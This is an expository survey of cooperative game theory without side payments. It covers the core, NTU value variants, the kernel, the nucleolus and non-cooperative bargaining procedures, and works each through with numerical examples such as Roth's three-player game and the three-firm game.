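Trade without money always produces a balanced game if each trader finds any average of two bundles at least as good as the worse one. Suppose every coalition in a balanced family can reach a payoff list u by sharing out its own goods. Each trader can then be given the weighted average of the bundles they would get in these coalitions. The weights on each trader's own goods add up to 1, so these averages use exactly the goods available. Each average is at least as good as the worst bundle in it, so everyone gets at least their payoff in u.

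If groups can also form with only a fraction of each member's goods, blocking becomes easier. The *fuzzy core* contains the allocations that no such group can block. Earlier results covered continuous utilities. Song, Liu and Cui (2026), in *Non-emptiness of the Fuzzy Core for Exchange Economies with Discontinuous Utility*, proved that the fuzzy core can also be non-empty when a small change in a bundle makes a trader's utility jump. Their condition requires that the objections to an unstable allocation also work against nearby unstable allocations.

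The same averaging works for public goods that everyone can use, provided nobody dislikes any of them. Martínez Mori and Toriello give the example of three bus riders who each pay a dollar. Two of them live and work downtown, and the third needs a long, expensive line to the suburbs. The downtown riders could use their two dollars to run a short line frequently, so the core limits how much of the budget can go to the suburban rider. Checking whether a given plan is in the core is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

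In a marriage market, a matching is *stable* if nobody would rather be single and no man and woman both prefer each other to their present partners. The core is the set of stable matchings. If nobody is indifferent between two partners, the core is the same whether blocking requires every member of a coalition to gain or only some to gain and none to lose, because anyone whose payoff stays the same has kept the same partner.

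A cycle like that of x, y and z cannot occur in a marriage market, because two of any three people are on the same side. Longer cycles alternate between men and women, so they have an even number of members. If everyone in such a cycle splits their time between two partners, they can instead form couples from every second link and do no worse. This is why a marriage market always has a stable matching, while friends choosing room-mates may have none. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley's procedure, in which one side makes offers and the other keeps the best so far, finds a stable matching quickly. Faenza and colleagues showed that Scarf's algorithm can also find one in polynomial time if ties are broken in a particular way. But in some markets it can reach only an exponentially small fraction of the stable matchings.

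Scarf's algorithm is more useful when simpler methods fail, such as when couples look for jobs together. Its solution may then split people's time between several groups. Economists round this to whole assignments, which may slightly exceed limits such as the number of places available.

### Which axioms single out the core

In *An axiomatization of the core of cooperative games without side payments* (1985), Bezalel Peleg proved that on games with a non-empty core, the core is the only solution that is never empty, gives no player less than they could get alone, is consistent with the Davis-Maschler reduced game and satisfies the converse of that consistency property. His theorem for balanced games with side payments uses superadditivity instead of the converse property.

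If the supply of possible players is infinite, the converse property is unnecessary. Albizuri and Sudhölter (2014), in *On the Core of Games with Communication Structures*, explain why, and extend the result to games where only players who can communicate may form coalitions. The other properties keep a solution inside the core. To show that the solution must include any given core list, they add a player who gets 0 and choose the new coalitions' options so that the enlarged game's core contains only that list with the extra 0. The solution can't be empty, so it must choose this enlarged list. Removing the added player restores the original game, and consistency then requires the solution to include the original list.

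Peleg's theorem assumes non-levelness, and the cycle shows what can go wrong without it. Suppose all three players agree on (1, 1, 1) and z leaves with 1. In the reduced game for x and y, y can work with z and get 2 while z gets the agreed 1. So (1, 1) is not in the core of the reduced game, although (1, 1, 1) is in the core of the original. In the reduced game, z can join y without gaining anything, but blocking in the original game requires z to gain too.

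Bhattacharya avoids this problem with a different reduced game, in which the remaining players cannot work with anyone who left. They can either keep their agreed payoffs or, if they could have reached those payoffs without the others, renegotiate among themselves. The core is the only solution that is non-empty in one-player games, never chooses a payoff list that the grand coalition could improve for everyone, is consistent with this reduced game, and satisfies the converse of consistency. This holds on the class of all games in which the payoffs that players would accept are bounded, including games with an empty core. The solution cannot choose a list that a coalition S could block, because after everyone else left, the members of S could all do better by renegotiating. The solution would then have to reject their shares, which would violate consistency.

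## Games without side payments: value, kernel and nucleolus

An outcome is in the core if no coalition can make all its members better off by leaving, so checking this doesn't require comparing one person's gain with another's loss. The other three solutions seem to need such comparisons. The Shapley value divides totals of several people's payoffs, the kernel sets one player's possible gain equal to another's, and the nucleolus ranks the complaints of different groups on a single scale. Money provides a common scale when side payments are allowed, but each solution needs a substitute when they are not.

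### Shapley's method

Shapley found a replacement in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (1969). His method has four steps:

1. Choose a positive weight λᵢ for each player i.
2. Pretend that the players can transfer weighted utility freely. A coalition's worth is then the largest weighted total it can reach, v_λ(S) = max Σ λᵢxᵢ over the lists x in V(S).
3. Compute the Shapley value of this game and divide each player's share by his or her weight.
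4. If the grand coalition can reach the resulting payoff list without any transfers, the list is a value of the original game. If it cannot, try other weights.

Most authors call the result the NTU value or the λ-transfer value. For example, a landlord and a farmer have 75 to divide and get nothing if they disagree. The landlord's utility equals the money he receives, and the farmer's is the square root of what she receives. With equal weights, the largest total utility is 75.25, which they reach when the farmer receives only 0.25. Half of that total is about 37.6, but the farmer's utility cannot exceed √75, or about 8.7, so equal weights do not work. With a weight of 10 for the farmer, the weighted total is largest when she receives 25. It is then 50 + 10 × 5 = 100, so each share is 50. This gives the landlord a utility of 50 and the farmer 50/10 = 5, the same utilities they get from the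 money.

This is also the division that John Nash's 1950 solution to the bargaining problem selects. Nash's solution maximizes the product of the two players' gains over what they would get if they disagreed, which here is 50 × 5 = 250. To see why the two methods agree, let dᵢ be player i's payoff from working alone and y a payoff list found by Shapley's method. The Shapley value splits the weighted gain equally, so

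λ₁(y₁ − d₁) = λ₂(y₂ − d₂).

Since y also maximizes the weighted total, the edge of V(12) has slope −λ₁/λ₂ at y. By this equation, that slope equals −(y₂ − d₂)/(y₁ − d₁), which is also the slope at y of the curve through y along which the product of the gains stays constant. The curve is therefore tangent to the edge at y, and if V(12) is convex, no list in it gives a larger product.

If we counted the farmer's utility in hundredths, her weight would fall by a factor of 100 and the money would be divided as before. The weights are the rates at which the players can exchange payoffs along the edge of V(N) at the chosen list, so they don't measure how much the landlord's pleasure matters compared with the farmer's. Aumann (1983), in *An Axiomatization of the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, compares them to market prices, which also have to be found together with the outcome. He shows that suitable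 weights do not always exist, using an example he calls highly pathological, in which two players can each secure 0 alone but can only reach lists below 0 together.

### Aumann's axioms

Aumann's report, which appeared in a journal in 1985, characterizes the value without mentioning weights. A solution assigns a set of payoff lists to each game, and he adds two games by adding every list that a coalition can reach in one to every list that it can reach in the other. These are his axioms:

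- *Non-emptiness*: every game in the class has at least one value.
- *Efficiency*: every value lies on the edge of V(N).
- *Conditional additivity*: if y is a value of one game and z a value of another, y + z is a value of their sum whenever it is efficient there.
- *Unanimity*: in the unanimity game of a coalition T, played with side payments, the only value gives each member of T an equal share of the 1 and everyone else 0.
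- *Scale covariance*: changing the unit of a player's utility changes that player's payoff accordingly and nothing else.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: a value remains a value if the grand coalition loses some of its other options and the smaller coalitions keep all of theirs.
- *Closure invariance*: adding the limit points of a coalition's set makes no difference. This axiom is purely technical.

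Efficiency, conditional additivity and unanimity are adapted from Shapley's axioms for games with side payments, while scale covariance and independence come from Nash. Aumann proved that only the weighted method satisfies all seven axioms on the class of games for which it gives at least one value. Without independence, other solutions also satisfy the remaining axioms, but they give only values that the weighted method also gives.

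Critics had attacked the independence axiom in Nash's theory. Aumann defends it with a story about a committee he sat on, which chose "Adams" as a speaker over "Brown" and "Clark". He remembered that Brown could not have come and suggested reopening the discussion. His colleagues, all eminent theorists, laughed. The story doesn't settle the matter, because the committee had already decided. If the members had known from the start that Brown was unavailable, Clark's supporters might have bargained differently.

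The theorem also requires the edge of V(N) to be smooth. Suppose two players get nothing alone, and together can reach any list with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 6 and x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 8. The value is (4, 2), the corner where the two limits meet. Now add a game in which nobody can earn anything but the players can pay each other freely. The sum is an ordinary game with 6 to share, and its value is (3, 3). Since (4, 2) is also efficient in the sum, conditional additivity would make it a value too. This conflict can't arise when the edge is smooth, because two efficient lists can then add up to an efficient list only if they have the same weights.

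### Roth's example

In *Values for Games without Sidepayments*, Roth (1980) argued that the method can give results that rational players would never accept. In his best-known example, players 1 and 2 can get ½ each by working together. If player 3 works with either of them, the partner gets only p, a number between 0 and ½, and player 3 gets 1 − p. Anyone left out or working alone gets 0. The three players together can only choose one of the pairs or draw lots among the pairs.

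Players 1 and 2 prefer their own partnership to every other outcome and can form it without player 3. Roth therefore considered (½, ½, 0) the only reasonable outcome, and it is also the only one in the core. But with equal weights, each pair can obtain a total of 1, as can all three players together, so the Shapley value gives each player ⅓. The players can achieve these payoffs on average by choosing a pair at random. If p = 0.4, for example, they choose players 1 and 2 with probability 4/9 and each of the other pairs with probability 5/18. No other positive weights give payoffs that the players can achieve.

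The mistake, if it is one, comes from converting the game, not from the Shapley value. In the original game, player 3 is a poor partner because he cannot offer anyone more than p. The converted game lets him share the total of 1 freely, so he becomes as attractive a partner as the others. The nucleolus of the converted game would also give everyone ⅓, as would any other rule that selects a single division and treats interchangeable players equally.

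Wayne Shafer published a similar example, set in a market, in the same year. In its simplest version, one trader has a loaf and another has a cheese. Each needs bread and cheese in equal amounts, so their utility is the smaller of the two quantities. A third trader has nothing but enjoys either good, with a utility of half the total quantity. Shapley's method gives the third trader a sixth of the loaf and a sixth of the cheese. This is because the trader with the loaf has no use for bread alone, while the third trader would get ½ from it. The converted game counts this ½ as a gain that the two could share, although the third trader has nothing to give in return.

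Aumann (1985), in *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, replied that the outcome of Roth's game is less certain than it looks. Suppose p is 0.49 and player 3 approaches player 1 first. If player 1 refuses, player 3 may sign with player 2, and player 1 will get nothing. Player 1 may sensibly give up 0.01 to avoid that risk, and player 2 can reason the same way. All three partnerships are then possible, so player 3 has a real chance of joining one.

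This reply is convincing only when p is close to ½. The method also gives everyone ⅓ when p is 0.01, where it is hard to see why player 1 would accept player 3's offer instead of calling player 2. Roth (1986) was not persuaded, in a reply also titled *On the Non-Transferable Utility Value*, and Aumann (1986) responded in the same issue.

Aumann's paper on the axioms offers another defence of the value, as a compromise that is reasonable given the options open to every coalition. He does not claim that it is stable in the way a core outcome is. An arbitrator might use it even if players 1 and 2 would not. On this view, a game can also have several values, just as several laws can apply to one case. But an arbitrator would still have to explain to players 1 and 2 why they should give up a third of what they could get without player 3.

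Anyone who accepts both Roth's outcome (½, ½, 0) and the value for games with side payments must deny that conditional additivity holds in general. Suppose Roth's game is added to the game in which nobody can earn anything but everyone can pay everyone else. The sum is a game with side payments in which any two players have 1 to share, and its only value is ⅓ each. But if (½, ½, 0) were a value of Roth's game, conditional additivity would make it a value of the sum, because it is efficient there. Denying conditional additivity is reasonable, because the freedom to make payments changes what player 3 can offer even if nobody ends up paying anything.

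In *Comments on Roth's Paper*, Harsanyi (1980) argued more broadly that cooperative solutions often have similar difficulties, and that the best way to avoid them is to model the bargaining itself as a non-cooperative game. In this example, however, the core gives exactly the answer Roth wanted.

### Two rival values

Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, lists three minimum requirements for a value without side payments. It should equal the Shapley value when side payments are possible, equal Nash's solution for two players, and not depend on the units of utility. Shapley's method meets these requirements, as do the methods Harsanyi proposed in 1963 and Michael Maschler and Guillermo Owen introduced in 1989.

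Harsanyi's method also starts from weights, but it requires every coalition to have a payoff list that it could achieve. Each coalition gives its members a dividend that is equal in weighted terms. A player's payoff in a coalition S is the sum of the dividends from all the coalitions inside S that contain the player, divided by the player's weight. The dividend of S itself is set so that this list lies on the boundary of V(S). The weights must be such that the grand coalition's list maximizes the weighted total. The outcome therefore shares weighted gains equally and maximizes their total, using the same weights for both.

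In Roth's game, with equal weights, players 1 and 2 get a dividend of ½ each. Player 3 and either partner get only p each, because the partner cannot get more. Without a dividend for all three, the payoffs would be ½ + p, ½ + p and 2p, which add up to 1 + 4p. They must add up to 1, so the last dividend is −4p/3 each, and the payoffs are

(½ − p/3, ½ − p/3, 2p/3).

This is almost Roth's answer when p is close to 0. When p is close to ½, it is almost ⅓ each, which fits Aumann's argument about the fear of being left out. Hart wrote in *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets* (1985) that the difficulties in both examples "disappear" with Harsanyi's solution. In the version of Shafer's market described above, Harsanyi's solution gives the third trader nothing. Roth aimed his objection at both methods, and strictly speaking it still applies, since player 3 gets something whenever p is positive.

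Maschler and Owen began with games in which every coalition can exchange its members' payoffs at fixed rates, which may differ between coalitions. Hart calls these hyperplane games in *On Prize Games*. The players arrive in a random order, and each receives the most the group can give them after those already there get their payoffs. The value is the average over all orders. For other games, Maschler and Owen replace the boundary of each V(S) with a hyperplane that touches it at the payoff list chosen for S, and they require that list to be the value of the resulting game for S. For two players, this gives Nash's bargaining solution.

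In Roth's game, the pairs' payoffs are then (½, ½) for players 1 and 2, and p and 1 − p when player 3 works with either. The value for all three is the average of these three outcomes:

| Solution | p = 0.1 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Core | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| Shapley's method | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |
| Harsanyi | (0.47, 0.47, 0.07) | (0.37, 0.37, 0.27) |
| Maschler and Owen | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) |

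By Roth's standard, the Maschler-Owen value does worse than Shapley's method, because player 3 gets more as his offers to the others get worse. He benefits from the 1 − p he would keep in a partnership, although nobody would choose to be his partner. However, Hart and Mas-Colell (1996) gave a bargaining procedure that leads to this value, a foundation that competing values lack.

A 1972 example by Owen supports it. Player 1 can earn 1 with player 2's help. He can reward player 2 by sending money, but three quarters of it is lost on the way. Player 3 is a banker whose only ability is to transfer money without loss. Shapley's method gives (½, ½, 0). It treats utility as transferable, so players 1 and 2 don't need a bank and the banker adds nothing. In the actual game, though, they can reach (½, ½) only by using the bank.

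The other two methods pay the banker for a service that players 1 and 2 need, and both start from what those two could do without the banker. In Harsanyi's method, they would get 1/5 each, because player 1 would have to send 4/5 for player 2 to receive 1/5. The banker's help adds 3/5, which the three share equally, giving (2/5, 2/5, 1/5). In Maschler and Owen's method, the pair would settle on Nash's solution, (½, ⅛), and the value for all three is (½, ⅜, ⅛).

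The axioms do not explain these differences. Hart proved that Harsanyi's solution satisfies axioms formally the same as Aumann's, except that they apply to a payoff list for every coalition instead of only one for the grand coalition. The choice between Harsanyi's solution and Shapley's therefore depends on how seriously one takes what smaller coalitions would actually agree on. Hart conjectured that Shapley's method may suit large games better, since it relies less on intermediate coalitions.

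### The kernel

Serrano's reading of the kernel as a bargain between players with outside options requires no comparison of utilities, and he and Ken-Ichi Shimomura extended it to games without side payments in 1998. Let oₖₗ be player k's outside option without l. Describe the edge of V(N) by an equation g(x) = 0, and let gₖ be the rate at which g changes with k's payoff. A payoff list x on the edge is in their kernel if

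gₖ(x)·[oₖₗ − xₖ] = gₗ(x)·[oₗₖ − xₗ] for every two players k and l.

The ratio gₖ/gₗ is the amount that l must give up for k to gain one unit. It replaces Shapley's weights. With side payments every gₖ is 1, and the equation becomes that of the ordinary prekernel. For two players and a convex set V(12), the equation gives Nash's solution.

If the set is not convex, the equation can have several solutions. Iñarra and colleagues describe two people who must agree on how to split two dollars. Each gets one unit of utility per dollar up to one dollar and four units per dollar after that. The kernel contains the equal split, with utilities (1, 1), and the two splits that give one player 11/8 dollars and the other 5/8, with utilities 5/2 and 5/8. In the unequal splits, the player with more loses 4 units of utility for every unit the other gains, and 5/2 is 4 times 5/8, so the equation holds. The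 equal split satisfies the equation only because the players are in the same position, and the product of their utilities is lower there than at any nearby split.

The kernel handles Roth's example better than Shapley's method does. At (½, ½, 0), with payoffs exchanged one for one, player 1 could get ½ without player 3. Player 3 could get only 0 without player 1, because player 2 would not give up ½ for p. So neither would gain or lose by dropping the other. Players 1 and 2 would each lose ½ − p by replacing the other with player 3, so the kernel's equations hold for every pair. But if p is at least ¼, they also hold at the Maschler-Owen value.

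Serrano and Shimomura's kernel can be empty. The proof that the ordinary kernel exists rules out cycles in which each player has a larger surplus against the next than the next has in return. This step relies on each coalition having one excess, whichever member would take it. Without side payments, a coalition may be able to give one member a large gain and another none, so it can support a strong threat by the first and no threat by the second, which makes cycles possible. Iñarra and colleagues add that Serrano and Shimomura's kernel does not lie inside some versions of the bargaining set.

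One way to restore existence is to weaken the condition. Gooni Orshan and José Zarzuelo proposed in 2000 that each player's differences in surplus with all the others should average zero, instead of each difference being zero. The payoffs that satisfy this condition form the *average prekernel*, which allows player 1 to have an advantage over player 2 if player 3 has an equal advantage over player 1. With side payments it is the same as the prekernel, because advantages cannot form a cycle. If some surpluses were unequal, some player would therefore have an advantage over somebody and a disadvantage against nobody, and that player's average would be positive. Orshan, Federico Valenciano and Zarzuelo proved that, without side payments, the average prekernel is non-empty for a restricted class of games that they called boundary-separating.

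### The nucleolus

The nucleolus has been the hardest to extend, because a coalition's complaint can no longer be an amount of money. In 1975 Ehud Kalai set out the conditions a measure of complaint should satisfy. It should depend only on the members' payoffs and on V(S), be zero when these payoffs lie on the boundary of V(S), fall when every member gets more, and change continuously. Any such measure gives a version of the nucleolus, which lies in the core whenever the core is not empty.

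Many measures meet these conditions, and the choice among them matters even in games with side payments. In those games, measuring the largest total by which a coalition's members could improve on their present payoffs gives the ordinary nucleolus, while measuring the largest amount that every member could gain at once gives the per-capita nucleolus. Without side payments, both measures also depend on the units of each player's utility. If we counted the farmer's utility in hundredths, a gain of one unit for everybody would give the farmer only a hundredth as much as before, and the nucleolus could change.

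The kernel avoids this problem by using the exchange rates at the edge of V(N), but the nucleolus cannot easily do the same. The kernel's equations test one payoff list at a time, so they need only the rates at that list. The nucleolus compares complaints across lists, and the rates may differ from one list to another. One could instead fix the weights first, as Shapley did, and compute the nucleolus of the converted game, but Roth's objection would then apply again.

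The nucleolus also need not be unique. The uniqueness proof for games with side payments uses the fact that a coalition's excess at the midpoint of two divisions is the average of its excesses at the two. If the boundary of V(S) bulges outward, the excess at the midpoint can exceed that average, so the midpoint need not be an improvement.

A marriage market with two men and two women shows that no choice of measure can solve this. Each man prefers a different woman, and each woman prefers the man who would rather have the other. A favourite partner is worth 2, the other is worth 1 and being single is worth 0. Of the two ways to pair everyone off, one gives both men 2 and both women 1, and the other does the reverse. Exchanging the roles of men and women leaves the game unchanged but turns one outcome into the other. A solution that treats the two sides alike and contains only efficient outcomes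 must therefore include both or neither. With side payments, the nucleolus could be a point between them, as it is when every glove owner gets one half.

Iñarra and colleagues call the existing generalizations "somewhat problematic", and none has become standard. Anyone who uses one has to justify a particular way of measuring complaints, and may still have several outcomes to choose from.

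## Why coalitions are taken as given, and the bargaining procedures offered in support

The worths in the three-firm game do not specify which firm makes the first call, whether firm 1 may join later if firms 2 and 3 sign first, whether firm 2 could cancel that contract, or what firm 1 would do to prevent it. The core, the kernel, the nucleolus and the Shapley value ignore these details. Serrano notes that cooperative theory mostly takes as given that a coalition has formed and that its members have a certain set of payoffs open to them.

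### Reasons for leaving the procedure out

Coalitions are taken as given mainly because predictions can depend heavily on the bargaining procedure, which analysts seldom know. Strategies are left out of the coalitional form for the same reason. Rogna (2019), in *Coalition Formation and Bargaining Protocols*, reports Faruk Gul's complaint that non-cooperative results also depend on the analyst's choice of equilibrium concept, and that one game may have many equilibria. Rogna adds that with many players and possible moves, the game tree becomes too large to understand without a guide, which the coalitions' worths provide.

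Superadditivity is another reason to take the grand coalition as given, and Serrano concentrates on the case in which "cooperation is totally successful". But superadditivity does not ensure that the grand coalition forms. With M = 48, firms 2 and 3 might sign a contract worth 40 before anyone contacts firm 1, and the other 8 would go unearned.

### Players already divided into groups

In 1974 Robert Aumann and Jacques Drèze dropped the assumption that everyone works together and started from a given partition of the players into groups. Each group divides exactly its own worth among its members, so no money passes between groups. *Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions* (Chalkiadakis, Elkind and colleagues, 2014) summarizes Aumann and Drèze's reasons for expecting such partitions even in superadditive games. The law may forbid the grand coalition, or some players may be unable to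 communicate. Some may do better by bargaining inside a smaller group. Others may have motives that nobody can measure, so the worths omit them.

Aumann and Drèze applied each solution to the given partition. Suppose that firms 2 and 3 work together and firm 1 works alone. A core division must still satisfy coalitions that cut across the groups. Firm 1 gets nothing, so firm 2 must get at least 20 and firm 3 at least 30, or one of them could gain by joining firm 1. Together they have only 40, so the core is empty. The kernel and the nucleolus both split the 40 into 15 and 25, as the bargaining set does. The Shapley value treats each group as a separate game and ignores what firms 2 and 3 could earn with firm 1, so they get 20 each.

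These calculations cannot explain why firms 2 and 3 are together in the first place. Sergiu Hart and Mordecai Kurz tried to explain the partition itself in 1983. In their theory everyone still shares v(N), but the members of a group bargain with the others as one party. They valued each player's position using a formula that Guillermo Owen had proposed in 1977. It averages the players' contributions as the Shapley value does, but only over orders in which the members of each group arrive one straight after another. With M = 48 it gives:

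| Groups | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All separate, or all in one group | 11 | 16 | 21 |
| 12 and 3 | 14.5 | 19.5 | 14 |
| 13 and 2 | 14.5 | 9 | 24.5 |
| 23 and 1 | 4 | 19.5 | 24.5 |

A partition is stable if no set of players can regroup so that all of them gain. Any two firms gain 3.5 each by bargaining together, so the firms will not stay separate. Once a pair has formed, neither member can gain by changing partners, because each firm gets the same amount with either partner. All three pairs are therefore stable, and the theory does not predict which will form. To apply the test in larger games, Hart and Kurz also had to assume what a player's former partners do after the player leaves, and they considered more than one assumption.

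### A bargaining game for the core

Another defence accepts that the bargaining procedure matters and tries to specify one. If a bargaining game in which each player acts alone and in their own interest always ends in the core, then the core summarises that game's outcomes. John Nash began this line of work, known as the Nash program, in 1953. Bergin and Duggan, in *An Implementation-theoretic Approach to Non-cooperative Foundations*, describe its goal as finding credible models of negotiation whose equilibrium outcomes agree with a cooperative solution. The usual equilibrium is *subgame perfect*: each player's plan is a best reply to the others' from every point the game could reach, so nobody relies on a threat they would not carry out.

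The argument for the core describes people making offers and leaving, but the core's definition contains no offers. In the discussion paper *A Noncooperative View of Coalition Formation and the Core*, written with Motty Perry, Reny (1992) judged that the core "would lose much of its appeal" without a noncooperative foundation. The published version, by Perry and Reny (1994), describes a game in continuous time, so that there is always time to reject a proposal outside the core before it takes effect.

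Platt (2008), in *Spoilers, Blocking Coalitions, and the Core*, sets out the rules:

- Any player may speak at any moment and propose a coalition and a division of its worth. A new proposal replaces the one under discussion.
- A proposal becomes binding when all its members have agreed to it. They may later change the payoffs or admit more players if all of them consent, but they cannot move to another coalition.
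- Any member of a binding coalition may end its bargaining. The whole coalition then leaves with the agreed payoffs.
- Players who never leave get what they can make alone.

Perry and Reny considered *stationary* strategies, which depend on the present situation and not on how the players reached it. If the game and all its subgames have a core, the payoffs from equilibria in such strategies are exactly the core divisions. In the three-firm game, this condition requires M to be at least 45. With M = 48, suppose the firms are about to settle on 16 each. Firm 3 can offer firm 2 a contract that pays 18 and keep 22, and firm 2 will accept. No such offer exists if the firms are about to settle on a core division.

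The restriction to stationary strategies matters more than it seems to. In 1994 Roger Lagunoff published a simpler game for the core without that restriction, and Platt found that Lagunoff's game can preserve an outcome outside the core. In Platt's example, three children are playing catch. A child alone gets 0. Children 1 and 2 can get up to 2 each as a pair, as can children 1 and 3, while children 2 and 3 can get up to 3 each. Currently all three play together, and children 1, 2 and 3 get 1, 4 and 1 respectively. Each child in turn may propose a coalition, which forms only if all its members propose it. If no coalition forms, the three continue playing together.

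Children 1 and 3 can block the present arrangement. But if child 1 proposes to pair with child 3, child 2 would be left with nothing, and so offers child 3 a pair in which each gets 3. Child 3 accepts and child 1 ends up alone. Child 1 foresees this and proposes nothing, so the arrangement survives.

Stationary strategies rule this out, because child 2 could not refuse the pair before a threat and accept it afterwards. If child 2 would accept 3 after the threat, child 2 would also accept it before, and child 3 would already have asked for it. Platt concludes that a procedure that yields all the core divisions and no others must either restrict what outsiders can do or ensure that a coalition's departure does not harm them. The core is therefore a better forecast where rivals cannot interrupt a deal than where they can make one of the partners a counteroffer.

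### Bargaining games for the Shapley value

Several bargaining procedures lead to the Shapley value. In one, from Hart and Mas-Colell's *Bargaining and Value* (1996), a player chosen uniformly at random proposes a division of v(N). The others reply in turn, and if all accept, the game ends. If anyone refuses, the players start again with probability δ. With probability 1 − δ, the proposer leaves with nothing, and the rest bargain over what they can make on their own.

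The calculation is easiest when δ = 0, so that a refusal always removes the proposer. If only two firms remain, the one that refuses is left alone with 0. The proposer can therefore keep everything, and each firm expects half before chance picks the proposer. Now let firm 1 propose with all three present and M = 48. If firm 2 or 3 refuses, they will share 40 without firm 1 and expect 20 each. Firm 1 must offer each of them 20, and it keeps 8. The other rows follow in the same way:

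| Proposer | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Firm 2 | 15 | 18 | 15 |
| Firm 3 | 10 | 10 | 28 |
| Average | 11 | 16 | 21 |

Serrano reports that the procedure has only one stationary equilibrium, and that its average payoffs are the Shapley value for every δ below 1. With δ = 0.9, firm 1 keeps 10.7 when it proposes. As δ approaches 1, every firm's proposal approaches (11, 16, 21), so in the limit it doesn't matter who proposes. Players are paid for what they add because a refusal puts the proposer's contribution at risk.

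A small change in the rules changes this result. Rogna describes a variant by Hart and Mas-Colell in which a randomly chosen responder, instead of the proposer, risks exclusion. Each player then expects an equal share, which is 16 for each firm. If all the players, including the proposer, run the same risk, the procedure leads to another solution, the solidarity value, in which a player's payoff depends on the average contribution of all the members of a coalition.

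In *Bidding for the Surplus*, Perez-Castrillo and Wettstein (2001) replaced the random choice of proposer with an auction. Each player offers every other player a payment for the right to propose. The winner is the player whose total offers to the others most exceed the total the others offered in return. The winner makes the promised payments and proposes a division. If anyone refuses it, the proposer leaves and the rest play again.

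With M = 48, firm 3 bids 1 to firm 1 and 6 to firm 2. If it wins, it pays these bids and offers each firm 10, which is what each would expect from sharing 20 without firm 3. Firm 1 ends up with 11, firm 2 with 16 and firm 3 with 48 − 20 − 7 = 21. If firm 1 wins instead, it pays 1 to firm 3 and receives 4 from firm 2, because its bid to firm 2 is −4. It then offers 20 to each of the others and again ends up with 11. The bids cancel any advantage or disadvantage of proposing, so the players receive the Shapley value exactly, not only on average. The proof does not need stationary strategies.

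*Bidding for the surplus* also contains a version for games where the grand coalition is not the best arrangement, in which the players form a partition with the largest total value. Bergantiños and Vidal-Puga adapted the auction to players who already belong to groups in *An implementation of the Owen value*. The members of each group first bid for control of its resources, and then the winners bid against each other. The result is the Owen value that Hart and Kurz used.

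### Bargaining games for the nucleolus

The procedures for the nucleolus cover fewer games. Rogna describes Serrano's 1993 procedure for three players in a superadditive game. One player makes an offer to the other two, who reply at the same time. If only one accepts, that player takes the offered amount, and the remaining two bargain over the rest. Each of them may threaten to hire the player who accepted, for the agreed amount. A proposer whose offer is refused loses a small amount.

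With M = 48, suppose that firm 3 offers 6 to firm 1 and 16 to firm 2, and only firm 2 accepts. Firms 1 and 3 have 32 left. Firm 1 could hire firm 2 and keep 4, while firm 3 could do so and keep 24. They split the other 4 equally, so firm 1 ends up with the same 6 it refused. The only equilibrium division is the nucleolus, but this holds only if the players propose in order of contribution, largest first. If only the first proposer changes, that player still gets their share of the nucleolus, but the other two may split the rest in many ways.

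Serrano's 1995 procedure allows any number of players but covers only problems like the Talmud's, in which creditors share an estate or partners share the surplus from a joint project. In the estate version, as Iñarra and colleagues describe it, the creditor with the largest claim proposes a division and the others reply in turn. A creditor who refuses an offer pools that amount with what the proposer still holds, and the two divide the total by the garment rule. A coin toss can replace the rule, with the winner getting the best result that the two claims allow and the loser getting the worst.

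Suppose the estate is 200 and creditor 3 offers 30 to creditor 1 and 75 to creditor 2, keeping 95. Creditor 1 refuses, and the toss decides how creditors 1 and 3 divide their combined 125. Creditor 1 gets 100 by winning and 0 by losing, or 50 on average. That leaves an average of 75 for creditor 3, who therefore gains nothing from the low offer. The only equilibrium outcome is (50, 75, 75), the nucleolus.

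### Prices that the next player may refuse

In these procedures the players know how much they can make and bargain only over shares. Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Pricing Mechanisms for Surplus Division*, let them decide what to do and how to share the gains at the same time. Their example is two sisters, Sophia and Victoria, who have inherited a firm. Suppose Sophia values selling it at 10 and keeping it at 0, while Victoria values selling it at 0 and keeping it at 6. One sister sets a price for each option, and the prices must add up to zero. The other chooses an option and pays its price, or receives money if the price is negative.

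If Sophia sets the prices, she pays Victoria 3 for selling the firm and charges her 3 for keeping it. Victoria then has 3 either way and is willing to sell, which leaves Sophia with 7. If Victoria may refuse the prices, she can have 6 by keeping the firm, so Sophia must pay her 6 to sell.

| Rule | Sophia sets prices | Victoria sets prices | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No right to refuse | (7, 3) | (5, 5) | (6, 4) |
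| Right to refuse | (4, 6) | (10, 0) | (7, 3) |

The sisters sell the firm in every case, so the rules affect only the division. Without the right to refuse, each sister receives on average the mean of what the two options are worth to her, plus half of what remains. With that right, the average division is the Shapley value of a game in which Sophia alone is worth 10, Victoria alone is worth 6 and the two together are worth 10. Funaki and colleagues prove both results for any number of players and options, with the remainder shared equally among all players in the first. They also designed an auction that gives the Shapley value regardless of the order.

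In this game, unlike most in the theory, the sisters' joint worth of 10 is less than the sum of their separate worths, 10 + 6. Each sister's worth assumes that she can impose her own choice, although they cannot both do so. These worths come from the rule that lets the last player refuse every price and then choose, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern define a player's worth as the amount she can secure whatever the others do.

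### How much the procedures support the solutions

Theorists usually choose the division they want before they write the bargaining rules. Maniyar (2026) does this openly in *Fair Combinatorial Auctions*. Suppose a seller has three identical licences, and two buyers, who value a licence at 10 and 8, each want one. The core includes the divisions (0, 10, 8) and (6, 6, 6), among others, where the shares go to the seller, the first buyer and the second buyer. Maniyar argues for the most equal core division, here (6, 6, 6), and then builds a bargaining game that always ends there. The seller proposes a division, and a buyer who refuses it leaves with a payment calculated from the value the buyers add. The target does not appear in the rules, but the exit payments keep the seller from taking more than the target allows.

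The coin toss in Serrano's 1995 procedure has a similar role, because its average result is the garment rule and the nucleolus is the only division that follows that rule for every pair. The core, the Shapley value, the nucleolus and equal division all have their own procedures, so having one doesn't show that a solution is right. Funaki and colleagues conclude only that an arbitrator who chooses between efficient procedures is also choosing between solutions. So someone who knows that a refusal puts only the proposer's place at risk has a reason to expect the Shapley value instead of equal shares.

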